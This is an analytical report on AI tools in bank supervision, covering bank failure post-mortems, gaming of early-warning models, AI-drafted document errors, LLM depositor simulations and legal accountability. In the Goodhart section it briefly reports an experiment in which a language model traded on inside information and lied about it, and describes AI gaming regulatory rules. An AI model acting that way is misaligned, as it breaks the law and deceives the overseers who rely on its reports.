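The most important errors are the distressed banks that a tool fails to flag, and these take the longest to count. An authority that supervises 100 banks, of which 1% reach distress each year, sees about one case a year, so it would need decades to estimate a hit rate with any precision. Twenty such authorities could collect about 20 cases in a year if each recorded, at a fixed date, which banks its tool had flagged, and later reported how many of the distressed banks were among them. They would have to agree on a definition of distress and publish false alarms too, but they wouldn't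 have to name any bank. Fernández and colleagues recommend that supervisors run joint experiments and share data standards, and a common record of flags and outcomes would be a good place to start.

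## Post-mortems of failed banks and of faulty official documents

Examiners documented serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank 16 months before it failed in March 2023. Most of the delay came after they had documented the weaknesses, while supervisors judged how serious they were and decided what to do about them. Flagging the weaknesses earlier and drafting documents faster could have shortened only part of the delay.

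### Silicon Valley Bank, date by date

Silicon Valley Bank invested much of its start-up clients' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

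The Federal Reserve (Fed) supervised the bank together with California's regulator and published a review of its own work seven weeks after the bank failed (Federal Reserve, 2023). The table draws on that review, mainly on *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2021 | Examiners grade the bank 2 overall and 1, the best grade, for liquidity |
| August 2021 | A new team, which handles larger banks, begins to examine liquidity |
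| 2 November 2021 | The team sends the bank six findings on liquidity |
| November 2021 | Supervisors consider a downgrade for weak governance but postpone it |
| 31 May 2022 | The bank receives three urgent findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors lower the overall grade to 3 and plan an enforcement agreement |
| 15 November 2022 | The bank receives a finding that its interest rate model is unreliable |
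| 1 December 2022 | The team warns senior officials that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Fed's Board on rising rates and use the bank as an example |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces that it has sold bonds and wants to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

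The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, not counting consumer matters. In the Federal Reserve's list, 15 concern information technology, data or outside vendors, and only seven concern liquidity or interest rates. Much of what supervisors had written about the bank was therefore about problems that did not cause the failure.

### Why the warnings took so long to matter

Until August 2021, examiners largely missed the liquidity risk. They relied on simple ratios from the bank's returns, which looked good because the bank held many bonds that it could, in principle, sell. The ratios did not reflect how quickly depositors might withdraw their money. One examiner covered interest rates, the bond portfolio and sometimes liquidity in two or three weeks. The good grade also kept later examinations short, because the Fed's guidelines called for lighter reviews of areas that seemed low-risk.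 When the new team examined liquidity with more specialists, it found basic faults immediately.

An earlier flag could have helped in those years, but only if the software had analyzed data on the depositors. A model that used the same ratios would have made the same mistake, and a model trained on examiners' grades would have learned to rate this bank as safe. Comparing the bank's growth and uninsured deposits with those of its peers would probably have shown that it was unusual.

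From late 2021, supervisors saw the weaknesses but underestimated them. They treated the liquidity findings as faults in the bank's methods and did not conclude that the bank might run out of cash. In a letter of August 2022, they still called its liquidity buffer sufficient. By the end of that month, the bank's own stress test showed that it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of stress. The bank's managers and its supervisors described this as an "operational shortfall", meaning the bank had the bonds but could not yet turn them into cash quickly enough.

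In October 2022, the bank changed two assumptions in the test, which lowered the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. A monitoring tool that followed only the reported shortfall would have recorded an improvement. A better tool could have flagged that new assumptions had lowered the requirement. But supervisors already knew about the changes and planned to check them in a review the following year.

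The Fed's own monitoring had also flagged Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal report of June 2022 listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital, and Silicon Valley Bank was larger than any bank ranked above it. It failed the San Francisco Fed's quarterly screens for earnings from early 2022 and for liquidity from the end of that year. The review could not establish how these reports had influenced supervision. More such flags in 2022 would probably have had little effect.

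In other cases, supervisors understood a problem but did not act on it promptly. In autumn 2021, the new supervisory team thought the bank's governance might deserve a downgrade. Officials decided they lacked enough support for one because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. They waited for another examination, and the downgrade came about nine months later.

The review's dates give a rough idea of how much time faster drafting could have saved.

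| Step | Start | End | Days | What is known about the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal letter on the 2021 ratings | 21 July 2022, when supervisors present the ratings to the bank's board | 17 August 2022 | 27 | Probably writing and approval |
| Finding on the interest rate model | 1 November 2022, when supervisors discuss it internally | 15 November 2022 | 14 | Probably writing and approval |
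| Downgrade for interest rate risk | 1 November 2022 | Not issued by 10 March 2023 | 129 | Supervisors wanted to issue it together with other ratings |
| Enforcement agreement | 17 August 2022 | Still a draft on 10 March 2023 | 205 | Several offices had to comment, and some wanted to wait for further examinations |

The first two steps together took 41 of the 493 days between the first liquidity findings and the bank's closure, so software that wrote both letters instantly would have saved at most 41 days. It might also have shortened work on the enforcement agreement, but nobody has published how much of the 205 days was spent on drafting.

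The decision to combine the ratings was purely administrative. In its letter to the bank, *2022 CAMELS Exam* (Federal Reserve, 2022), the San Francisco Fed said it would issue the CAMELS ratings with another set in early 2023 to reduce duplication, a schedule that a better drafting tool would not have changed.

Earlier action might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* mainly blames the bank's managers and board, and acknowledges that stricter capital and liquidity requirements may not have prevented the failure.

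### Credit Suisse, Signature and United Fidelity

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had also found many problems at Credit Suisse before the bank collapsed. It reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022. It had recorded 382 points for the bank to fix and classed 113 of them as high or critical risks. From summer 2022, it told the bank to prepare for an emergency. Clients withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of that year, and UBS agreed to take the bank over on 19 March 2023.

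FINMA blamed its limited powers for part of the problem and asked for the authority to fine banks and for rules that make senior managers personally answerable. But limited powers do not fully explain the problem, because FINMA itself chose to grant the bank relief from capital requirements, a decision that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised in December 2024. Faster detection would have helped little with either the limited powers or the capital relief.

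Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, is a better case for faster drafting. Its main supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. The FDIC admitted that it had often told the bank about examination results too late and cited staff shortages in New York, according to San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank*. Since 2020, 40% of the examiner positions for large institutions had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. A drafting tool helps when examiners have reached their conclusions but nobody has time to write them up. An examiner must still check the draft, which takes time from the same small team.

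A more recent failure shows how little warning a bank's returns can give. At the end of June 2026, United Fidelity Bank of Indiana reported $16.7 million of noncurrent loans (mostly loans with seriously overdue payments). Three months later it reported $2.16 billion, about 70% of its loan book, according to Freedom Bunker's *FDIC Shutters $6BN Indiana Lender In Biggest Bank Failure In Two Years* (2026). Almost all of these loans were on apartment buildings. The authorities closed the bank in late November.

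An early-warning model that relied on bad loans would have found almost nothing in the June return. The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, knew more than the return disclosed. It had put the bank under an order in October 2023, partly because of poor lending practices, and it issued an emergency directive on 17 September 2026, before the bank filed its figures for that quarter. No public evidence yet shows when the examiners first recognised the scale of the losses. If they understood it only in September, a tool that checked rents and valuations in the loan files might have warned them earlier. If they already knew, something other than detection caused the delay.

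### How supervisors treat weak banks

These cases are a biased sample, because reviewers write post-mortems only when supervision has visibly gone wrong. Research on large numbers of banks gives a fairer picture, and it also suggests that supervisors usually notice trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy, and that they make troubled banks recognise losses, take enforcement action and eventually close the banks that fail.

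Noticing a problem at a bank is different from acting on it early. To measure the effect of acting, Correia and colleagues used differences in supervisory strictness during the global financial crisis that did not depend on the banks' condition. In a revised summary, they report that stricter supervision led banks to recognise more losses, which lowered their reported capital. It also made closure more likely and faster. The insurance fund lost less on each failure, but lending could contract. A supervisor who acts firmly on a false alarm may therefore hurt borrowers, and that harm can be much greater than the loss of the few hours an analyst spends checking a flag.

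The study also implies that a model trained on banks' accounts will underestimate the risk at banks whose supervisors are lenient. Supervisors usually decide to close a bank because its accounts show too little capital, but those accounts depend partly on whether supervisors have made the bank admit its losses. Lenient supervision therefore leaves the accounts looking healthier. United Fidelity's sudden losses could be an example if examiners forced the bank to recognise them, but the public figures don't show whether they did.

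*Supervision Matters* (2026), a research conference presentation, summarises related work on what examiners add to banks' published figures. Examiners' contribution is more valuable when they examine a bank on site and work close to it. Because examinations also speed up the recognition of losses, replacing visits with software that analyses banks' returns could make those returns less informative.

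None of this research tests whether an earlier warning leads to earlier action. Stephen Scott, head of the consultancy Starling Trust Sciences, asked in the title of an essay on the study whether supervision is "palliative care or preventative medicine". According to his summary in *Weekend Reading* (Scott, 2026), the study found that supervisors had become good at managing banks at imminent risk of failure. Supervisors who can close a bank in an orderly way may not be good at stopping it from getting into trouble three years earlier.

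### Is the obstacle evidence or the will to act?

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues that a lack of information was not the main problem at Silicon Valley Bank. She hired Starling to review the failure again and announced its first findings in September 2026. Supervisors knew or should have known about the main vulnerabilities by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide, which an early-warning model cannot settle.

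The Fed's 2023 review also says that Fed staff were slow to act, but it attributes the delay to a change in policy after 2018 that put more of the burden of proof on supervisors and made them reluctant to escalate problems. Starling's review attributes the delay to a much older culture of caution and clears the official in charge at the time, Randal Quarles. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had earlier objected to Starling's links with Quarles, said Starling's review rewrote history. The Fed announced Starling's findings without releasing the full report, so outsiders could not check the evidence.

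The older explanation is also hard to verify. It relies largely on interviews, and the 2023 review itself found no formal policy requiring supervisors to collect more evidence. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, called the review's conclusions about weakened supervision the most interesting in the report but also the most nebulous. The two reviews agree, though, that staff hesitated after they had the information, which is the important point for judging AI tools.

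Supporters of better tools can reply that clear evidence makes a decision easier to defend. Officials postponed the 2021 downgrade because they thought they had too little support for it, but much of that support was already in the files. Letters sent to the bank in March 2019, April 2020 and May 2021 all criticised its risk management but left the management grade at 2 (satisfactory). A retrieval assistant could have collected those passages in minutes and shown that the grade had been doubtful for years. This would have given an official who feared overturning a recent rating a stronger case for doing so.

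This is a good argument for using such tools, but it probably applies to only part of the delay. By late 2022, supervisors had the stress test shortfalls, the failed screens and the figures on withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's own summary calls the approach "too deliberative" and describes a culture that kept accumulating evidence in search of consensus. If software makes evidence easier to produce, officials in such a culture may ask for more of it. An error in an AI-drafted finding would also make it easy for the bank to challenge the rest.

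Supervisors may also hesitate because acting can reveal a bank's weakness, a worry that grows with stronger evidence of fragility. After discussing a downgrade, senior Fed officials considered removing the bank's chief executive from the San Francisco Fed's board, but they kept him there, partly to avoid signalling the bank's condition to the market (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

A third view is that supervisors acted often enough but on the wrong things. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners needed to direct their existing tools at core financial risks, and that tougher supervision alone would not fix the problem. The 15 findings on technology, data and vendors partly support this view, since supervisors had postponed a full examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023. A drafting tool that makes minor findings quicker to write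 could worsen this problem.

### What has changed in American supervision

The Fed now requires monthly reports through which examiners can take concerns directly to senior supervisors. This is a more direct remedy than a new model for the delay that Bowman describes. According to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026), she has also told examiners to focus on vulnerabilities that could damage a bank's finances or make it fail. The Fed is reviewing its open findings and plans to turn the less important ones into non-binding observations.

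Other changes make it harder for supervisors to act. In a November 2025 speech published by Mondo Visione, Fed governor Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 review, criticised a new rule on ratings for large banks. The rule removes the presumption that a large bank with significant deficiencies must face enforcement action. Supervisors began drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 because of that presumption. In October 2025, two other agencies proposed limiting most findings and enforcement actions to material financial risks. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* that the agencies had finalised their standards by late November 2026.

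The only downgrade that examiners managed to issue to Silicon Valley Bank rested largely on weaknesses in its board, risk management and audit, although a narrower focus might have given them more time for its bond portfolio. Barr argues that poor management rarely appears first as a capital or liquidity problem. If he is right, supervisors who need evidence of financial harm before they act will often have to wait until the problem shows in a bank's regulatory returns.

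Barr also warned of pressure to scale back examiner coverage. Even before the 2023 failures, the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. AI could help a smaller staff cover more banks, but it would also send them more flags, which helps only if they still have time to follow them up.

### Errors in official documents

The best-known case of AI errors in a commissioned government report comes from Australia. The government's employment department agreed to pay Deloitte, a consultancy, about A$440,000 to review an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

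Deloitte had delivered the report as finished work, and the department had accepted it. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, discovered the errors after publication, when he noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had not written. The false reference looked like an ordinary footnote, but he could recognise it because he knew the field.

The department published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Invented references are a typical fault of language models, though the disclosure does not prove that GPT-4o caused every error. The department maintained that the corrections left the report's substance and recommendations unchanged. That may be true, but invented sources give readers good reason to doubt the rest of the analysis.

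Software could have caught the non-existent works by looking up each reference in a library catalogue, and could have searched the judgment for the quotation. A supervisor could require both checks before anyone signs a draft.

Official records written by people can also mislead an AI system. The letter that downgraded Silicon Valley Bank is dated 17 August 2022, but the Federal Reserve (2023) published it under a file name that gives the year as 2023. A retrieval assistant that relied on file names for dates would place the downgrade five months after the bank had closed. Anyone who knows the case would notice the error, but few readers would spot a wrong year on a letter about an obscure bank. Software should compare the date in the file name with the date in the text and refer any mismatch to a person.

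Statements by senior officials need the same checking. In October 2026 Bowman said none of the 54 findings issued to Silicon Valley Bank since 2019 addressed its core interest rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. But the Fed's list includes six findings on liquidity and one on interest rate modelling. She may have meant that they criticised the bank's methods rather than the size of its risks, or the news report may have dropped a qualification. Checking an AI summary against the news report alone would not reveal this discrepancy.

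Rudge could check Deloitte's report because the department had published it and the sources it cited were supposed to be public. Most supervisory letters are confidential, and the Fed released those on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. Far fewer people could spot an invented reference in such a letter, and the bank would have little reason to report an error in its favour. Supervisors who use AI to draft confidential documents therefore need someone outside the drafting team to check a sample against the original files.

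## What theory predicts when banks know that AI is watching

A backtest uses data from a time when no bank was adjusting its figures to the model being tested. Once a supervisor uses the model, banks and depositors can respond to it, which may make its warnings less accurate or even cause the failures it predicts. The evidence is mostly theory and simulation, so it can show what might happen but not how often.

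### How a warning sign loses its value

Suppose a supervisor's model flags any bank whose equity is below 5% of its assets at the end of a quarter. Suppose also that a bank has €4.8 billion of equity and €100 billion of assets, a ratio of 4.8%. Three days before the quarter ends, the bank collects €5 billion it had lent short-term to other financial firms and uses the cash to repay its own short-term debt. Its assets fall to €95 billion, the ratio rises to 5.05%, and the model doesn't flag it. After the reporting date, the bank borrows and lends the €5 billion again. Its property loans, where losses are most likely, haven't changed. The ratio averages 4.81% over the quarter, so a supervisor who collected daily averages would still have flagged the bank.

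Suppose a model flags banks whose equity ratio falls below 5%. It was fitted to data in which low equity went with failure, from a time when banks had no such flag to avoid. Once a flag brings extra questions from the supervisor and perhaps a higher capital requirement, banks look for the cheapest way to stay above 5%. Some raise new equity and become safer. Others only adjust the quarter-end figure, so their ratio no longer reflects their risk. When the supervisor refits the model, equity gets less weight and other ratios get more, which gives banks a reason to manage those too.

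Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. According to the Lucas critique, named after Robert Lucas, this happens because past data reflect choices people made under the old rules, and new rules change those choices.

The damage depends on which banks manage their figures. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 banks, ten of them heading for distress, and varies which banks avoid the flag.

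| Banks that avoid the flag | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99 | 80% | 7.5% |
| 4 troubled, 49 healthy | 4 | 50 | 40% | 7.4% |
| 6 troubled, 33 healthy | 2 | 66 | 20% | 2.9% |
| 2 troubled, 66 healthy | 6 | 33 | 60% | 15.4% |

Troubled banks have more to hide, but healthy banks may find it easier to adjust because others are willing to trade with them. Precision could therefore rise or fall. The hit rate falls whenever a troubled bank avoids being flagged.

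Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), expects AI to make such gaming easier. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Danielsson (2026) argues that the rules for individual banks are a good target for profit-maximising software because they are public and change slowly. Such software might find ways to borrow that the rules don't count as borrowing, or get a portfolio through a stress test without reducing its risk. He calls this legal gaming "adversarial compliance". Banks' software also writes many of the reports that supervisors read, so reported risk could look low while real risk grows.

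Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, add in an article for the LSE's Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that AI could structure trades to reduce capital charges. They also doubt that a rule based on 30 days of assumed outflows will protect banks that use AI to manage their cash. Neither work gives an example of a bank's AI doing any of this. Both cite a controlled experiment in which a language model, told to obey securities law and maximise profit, traded on inside information and lied about it. The experiment is evidence that a model may break rules for profit, but quarter-end adjustments are often legal and banks can make them without AI. The likelier effect of AI is to help banks find such adjustments more easily.

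Keeping the threshold secret would help only until banks worked it out by seeing which of them supervisors questioned. A model with many inputs is harder to game with one adjustment, and inspectors who read loan files can find problems that the ratios don't show. A bank may also influence the model through the text it submits.

### Alerts that cause the run they predict

A leaked alert could start a run even if it was wrong. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, by Shreshth Rajan and Christopher Ruaño of Harvard College, includes a simplified calculation for Silicon Valley Bank that helps explain why. The bank has $173.1 billion of deposits, $13.0 billion of liquid assets and $174.0 billion of long-term assets that would fetch 85 cents on the dollar in a forced sale. If only the customers who need their money withdraw it, the bank can pay everyone in full. If everyone withdraws, it can raise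 only $160.9 billion, or 93 cents per dollar of deposits, and the last customers in the queue bear the loss.

Each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs. An alert that everyone has seen gives each depositor a reason to expect the others to withdraw their money. Even someone who thinks the alert is mistaken may withdraw, because others might believe it.

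Leaks would also make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose 8 of 100 flagged banks would have reached distress anyway, and leaks push another 5 into failure. Precision rises from 8% to 13%, although the model has become no better at finding weak banks. Supervisors who rescue a flagged bank make the model look less accurate.

Most flags are false alarms, so a leaked flag would usually concern a bank that was not about to fail. A sound bank would probably survive the leak, since the American record suggests that runs rarely bring down banks with strong fundamentals. A leak is more dangerous for a weak bank that could have recovered with a few more months. Supervisors therefore have good reason to limit who sees a flag, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the model.

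A fake alert could have the same effect as a real one. Danielsson recalls a fraud in 1814, when a man in uniform arrived in Dover with false news of Napoleon's death and the London market rose. A convincing fake report that a bank is failing could now spread in seconds. It might be more believable if it looked like it came from a system that supervisors are known to use.

### When banks and supervisors use the same models

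A supervisor's model is a useful check on a bank's model only if the two miss different things. If each misses a share *q* of risks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

If each model misses 10% of risks (*q* = 10%), two independent models together miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they together miss 5.5%. Identical models miss 10%, the same as one model alone.

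Danielsson expects the correlation to be high. Only a few firms can afford to build the strongest models, and authorities generally can't match them. Authorities must either use the same vendors as banks or run weaker models themselves, and those models were trained on much the same data. He names the Bank of Korea, which has its own platform and a domestic model, as the exception. The problem is worse for an authority than for a bank, because an authority is supposed to combine information from many banks and find risks that none of them can see. If all their systems share a blind spot, the authority may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

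In the tests described earlier, a copy of a model repeated some of the original's mistakes when reviewing the original's work, but two OpenAI models disagreed widely about which news articles pointed to a crisis. The number of vendors is therefore a crude measure of shared risk. Supervisors would learn more by running the models on the same cases and comparing their errors.

Only 24% of authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on AI adoption in the industry, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Global News.

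### Why Danielsson and Uthemann still want supervisors to have AI

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) don't expect AI to foresee financial crises. They argue that the data that would reveal growing fragility arrive too late. Before 2008, authorities did not have the data they needed, and the law prevented them from combining much of what existed. Crises also take years to build and tend to start where supervisors aren't looking. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* adds that AI needs fixed objectives and copes badly with strategic behaviour and "unknown unknowns".

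Another difficulty is that banks behave differently in a crisis. Danielsson describes them as maximising profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and caring mainly about survival on the remaining day. Twenty years of trading is about 5,000 days, so only about five would show how banks act when they fear for their survival. People come to trust AI during the other 4,995 days, but it is least reliable when they need it most. Danielsson and Uthemann call this "wrong-way risk".

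The argument is convincing for system-wide crises but weaker for single banks. Thousands of American banks have failed, often after similar losses, so a simple model can rank banks well by risk of failure. Checking a regulatory return also has clear rules and many past examples.

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to have AI mainly because banks' AI will be fast. When a shock hits, a bank can either stay or run, which means selling assets and withdrawing funding. The banks that run first get the best prices. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

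A simplified version of the choice shows why official help matters. Let *c* be the chance of a crisis, *a* the cost of running when there is none, and *B* the cost of staying when there is one. Running has the lower expected cost when

*c* > *a*/(*a* + *B*).

If *B* is 99 times *a*, a bank should run once the chance of a crisis exceeds 1%. If a central bank could lend quickly enough to reduce *B* to nine times *a*, the threshold would rise to 10%. In reality, each bank that runs raises *c* for the others.

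Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a fuller game-theoretic model and conclude that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how well authorities engage with AI. Banks' AI may buy assets and calm the market in a mild shock, but in a severe one, systems that receive the same signals may all sell. Markets could therefore look quieter from day to day and still have more extreme crashes.

Their remedies include AI engines inside supervisory departments, direct links for testing how banks' AI would respond to a shock, and facilities that lend automatically. They admit that most authorities will struggle to pay for the AI engines. An authority's AI could also have the same blind spots as the banks' systems. The direct links are the most promising proposal because a supervisor can test responses to many shocks without knowing which one will come. A bank's system might still behave differently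 in a test than when real money is at stake.

### What machine speed would do to sign-off

Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises which once unfolded over days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours. Suppose 20 banks request emergency loans within an hour, and an official needs 15 minutes to review each request. One official would take five hours, and five officials would take the full hour, with no time for questions. Requiring officials to approve each AI output would either delay the loans or make approval a formality.

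Even a fast answer from an AI takes time to check. In the talk *AI and financial stability*, Daníelsson (2025) compared two estimates of how much a 25% US tariff would reduce GDP. The Bank of Canada estimated 6%. The language model DeepSeek took 12 seconds to build its own model and estimated 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%. Someone asked to sign off on DeepSeek's estimate would need far longer than 12 seconds to find out why it was lower.

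With an automatic facility, officials would make their decision in advance by approving its rules, including which banks qualify, what collateral they must provide and when lending stops. They could study those rules for months, but one mistake could affect every bank at once, and the rules are most likely to be wrong in a crisis unlike earlier ones. A cap on total lending would limit the damage.

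The case for letting AI act without human approval of each action is strongest for lending against good collateral, because an unnecessary loan can be repaid the next day. It is much weaker for automatic warnings or restrictions, which could start a run. It hardly applies to ratings and inspection findings, where supervisors have weeks to check a draft.

### Bank runs with language models as depositors

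Real bank runs are too rare to test these ideas, so researchers have begun to simulate them. Rajan and Ruaño modelled Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors at each. In every round, GPT-4.1-mini decided whether each depositor would withdraw or stay, based on the bank's figures, whether the deposit was insured, how many people had just withdrawn and what the depositor's contacts had posted. It could also write a post for the depositor. Twitter data from March 2023 determined how the depositors were connected.

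In the one full run that Rajan and Ruaño report in detail, Silicon Valley Bank failed after withdrawals reached 30% and First Republic after they reached 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. This matches the real order of events, but the setup made that result more likely. The researchers scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline, set its closure point at 25% of deposits to match the actual outflow, and gave the regional bank much weaker links to the others.

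They then varied the links between banks, with 20 runs per setting. First Republic failed in 20% of runs when the banks only shared some depositors, in 65% when those depositors also had social networks, and in 85% when news of trouble also spread between banks. The difference between the last two figures, 13 and 17 runs out of 20, could be due to chance. The paper reports a tipping point at a news-spillover rate of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives, but the bank failed in 65% of the runs that had social networks and no news spillover.

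Other figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 81.3% of uninsured and 34.5% of insured depositors withdrew, but average withdrawals across the three equally large banks were only about 25%. The average can't be lower than the rates for both groups. The depositor figures may count withdrawal requests and the bank figures actual payments, since the simulation limits how much each bank pays out per round.

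Rajan and Ruaño compared GPT-4.1-mini with people in a laboratory experiment who chose between a fragile bank with a higher return and a safer one, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model moved towards the safer bank, and it withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high, as people did. Its choices varied less than theirs. The comparison covered only first-round decisions, before anyone had seen what others did, so it omits the later reactions among depositors that are central to a run. Replacing the language model with a fixed formula gave similar overall results, which suggests that the assumed links between depositors affect the outcome more than the language model does.

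Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, studied AI agents that manage deposits themselves. In each episode, fifteen agents using the same language model each held a deposit at one bank for up to 12 rounds. They ran five episodes with each of seven recent models. The bank could pay everyone if enough agents left their money in, but it failed in 27 of 35 episodes (77%). It failed every time with four of the models and never with DeepSeek's.

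Part of this fragility comes from the design. Each agent gave a percentage chance of withdrawing, and the software drew the action at random. With the published parameters, the bank becomes insolvent once about 57% of deposits have left. An agent that gave a chance of just 7% in every round would have a 58% chance of leaving within 12 rounds, so mild caution can be enough to make the bank insolvent. The prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. But mild caution does not explain all of the fragility, because the average stated chance rose towards 53% during the runs.

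When agents could form coalitions whose members promised to stay, failures fell to 26%. Early promises seemed to matter most, which fits Danielsson and Uthemann's view that expectations decide whether others run. Results also differed between models, which is relevant to their worry about shared software. If every depositor used the same model, the bank's survival could depend on which model that was. The experiment didn't mix models, so it can't show whether variety would help. Fu and colleagues state that their results are not forecasts of real crises.

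Experiments with simulated markets are another reason not to treat language models as stand-ins for people. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) found that language models reproduced broad patterns from laboratory markets only with certain settings for memory and randomness. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models mostly kept prices near fundamental value and rarely produced the booms and crashes that human traders produce.

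A supervisor can use such simulations to find combinations of conditions that might turn a small outflow into a run, then look for those conditions at real banks. Shared depositors are a good condition to look for, since they had a large effect in Rajan and Ruaño's model and supervisors could measure them. Supervisors can't use the simulations to estimate the probability of a run at a particular bank or to set a threshold for an alarm.

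## Rules on who answers for a drafted decision

When an AI draft leads a supervisor to a wrong decision, the authority answers to the bank for it, whoever signed the draft. In the euro area, the bank can read the reasons for the decision, reply to them and go to court. An American bank can reply and appeal within the agency, but courts have largely refused to review how much capital an agency requires. Different rules apply when banks use AI themselves, and most of these barely cover credit analysis drafted by AI.

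### A liquidity figure from the wrong row

Suppose a euro area bank holds €6.6 billion of liquid assets. In 30 days of stress it would pay out €7.2 billion and receive €1.7 billion, a net outflow of €5.5 billion. Its liquidity coverage ratio, which divides liquid assets by the net outflow, is 120%, above the legal minimum of 100%. The supervisor's AI agent takes the outflow from the wrong row, divides by the full €7.2 billion instead of the net figure, and gets 92%. It writes that the bank has fallen below the minimum and links to the bank's return.

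An analyst opens the link, finds the €7.2 billion figure and signs. A committee receives a two-page summary and worsens the bank's liquidity score, which also worsens its overall score. The committee raises the bank's capital requirement by 0.25% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The bank has €40 billion of risk-weighted assets, so it needs another €100 million of capital, and it objects.

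| Who | What they had | Could they have found the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The draft and the return | Yes, by checking which outflow the ratio uses |
| Committee | A summary giving the ratio as 92% | Only by asking for the calculation or the ratio the bank had reported |
| Bank | Its own figures | At once, if the draft decision states the 92% |

The bank can find this error most easily, so the supervisor's duty to give reasons also works as an error check, though it would not catch an error in the bank's favour.

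### What a euro area bank can demand

The 2013 EU regulation that gave the ECB its supervisory powers sets out a bank's procedural rights in Article 22. Before the ECB decides, it must let the bank comment, and it may base its decision only on objections the bank could comment on. It must also explain its reasons and, with exceptions, let the bank see its file. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the bank afterwards. The ECB's 2014 procedural regulation normally gives a bank two weeks to comment in writing and requires the reasons to include the material facts.

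These rights help the bank more when the draft decision shows the figures behind its conclusions. The bank's treasurer can correct the ratio in one email if the draft gives it as 92% and shows the division. If the draft mentions only "weak liquidity compared with peers", the bank may spend its two weeks defending its funding strategy without discovering the misread row. Language models easily produce such general sentences, so a supervisor that uses these models should require the figures and calculations behind every adverse conclusion.

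If the ECB keeps the decision, the bank has one month to ask for a review by the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five experts from outside the ECB's staff. The panel checks whether the decision complies with the regulation and gives its opinion within two months. The Supervisory Board must take the opinion into account and propose a new decision, which can have the same content as the old one. The bank usually has to comply in the meantime, unless the Governing Council suspends the decision.

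The bank can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. *ECB v Crédit Lyonnais* (2023) concerned a French bank that wanted its leverage ratio calculated without certain savings deposits it had to transfer to a state institution. The ECB agreed for only part of them. The General Court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice reinstated it because the lower court had substituted its own assessment for the ECB's. Judges may check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, complete and able to support the conclusion, but they may not decide for themselves how risky a bank is.

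A misread row is therefore among a bank's strongest grounds for challenging a decision, because it concerns the accuracy of the evidence. A complaint that the agent gave too much weight to one bad quarter would be much weaker. A bank that proved an error could still lose if the ECB's other reasons were enough to support the decision.

The bank could also argue that nobody examined its case properly. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held that an authority with wide discretion must examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. The analyst's signature would be some evidence that she examined the case, but a log showing that she approved 40 pages in three minutes would outweigh it.

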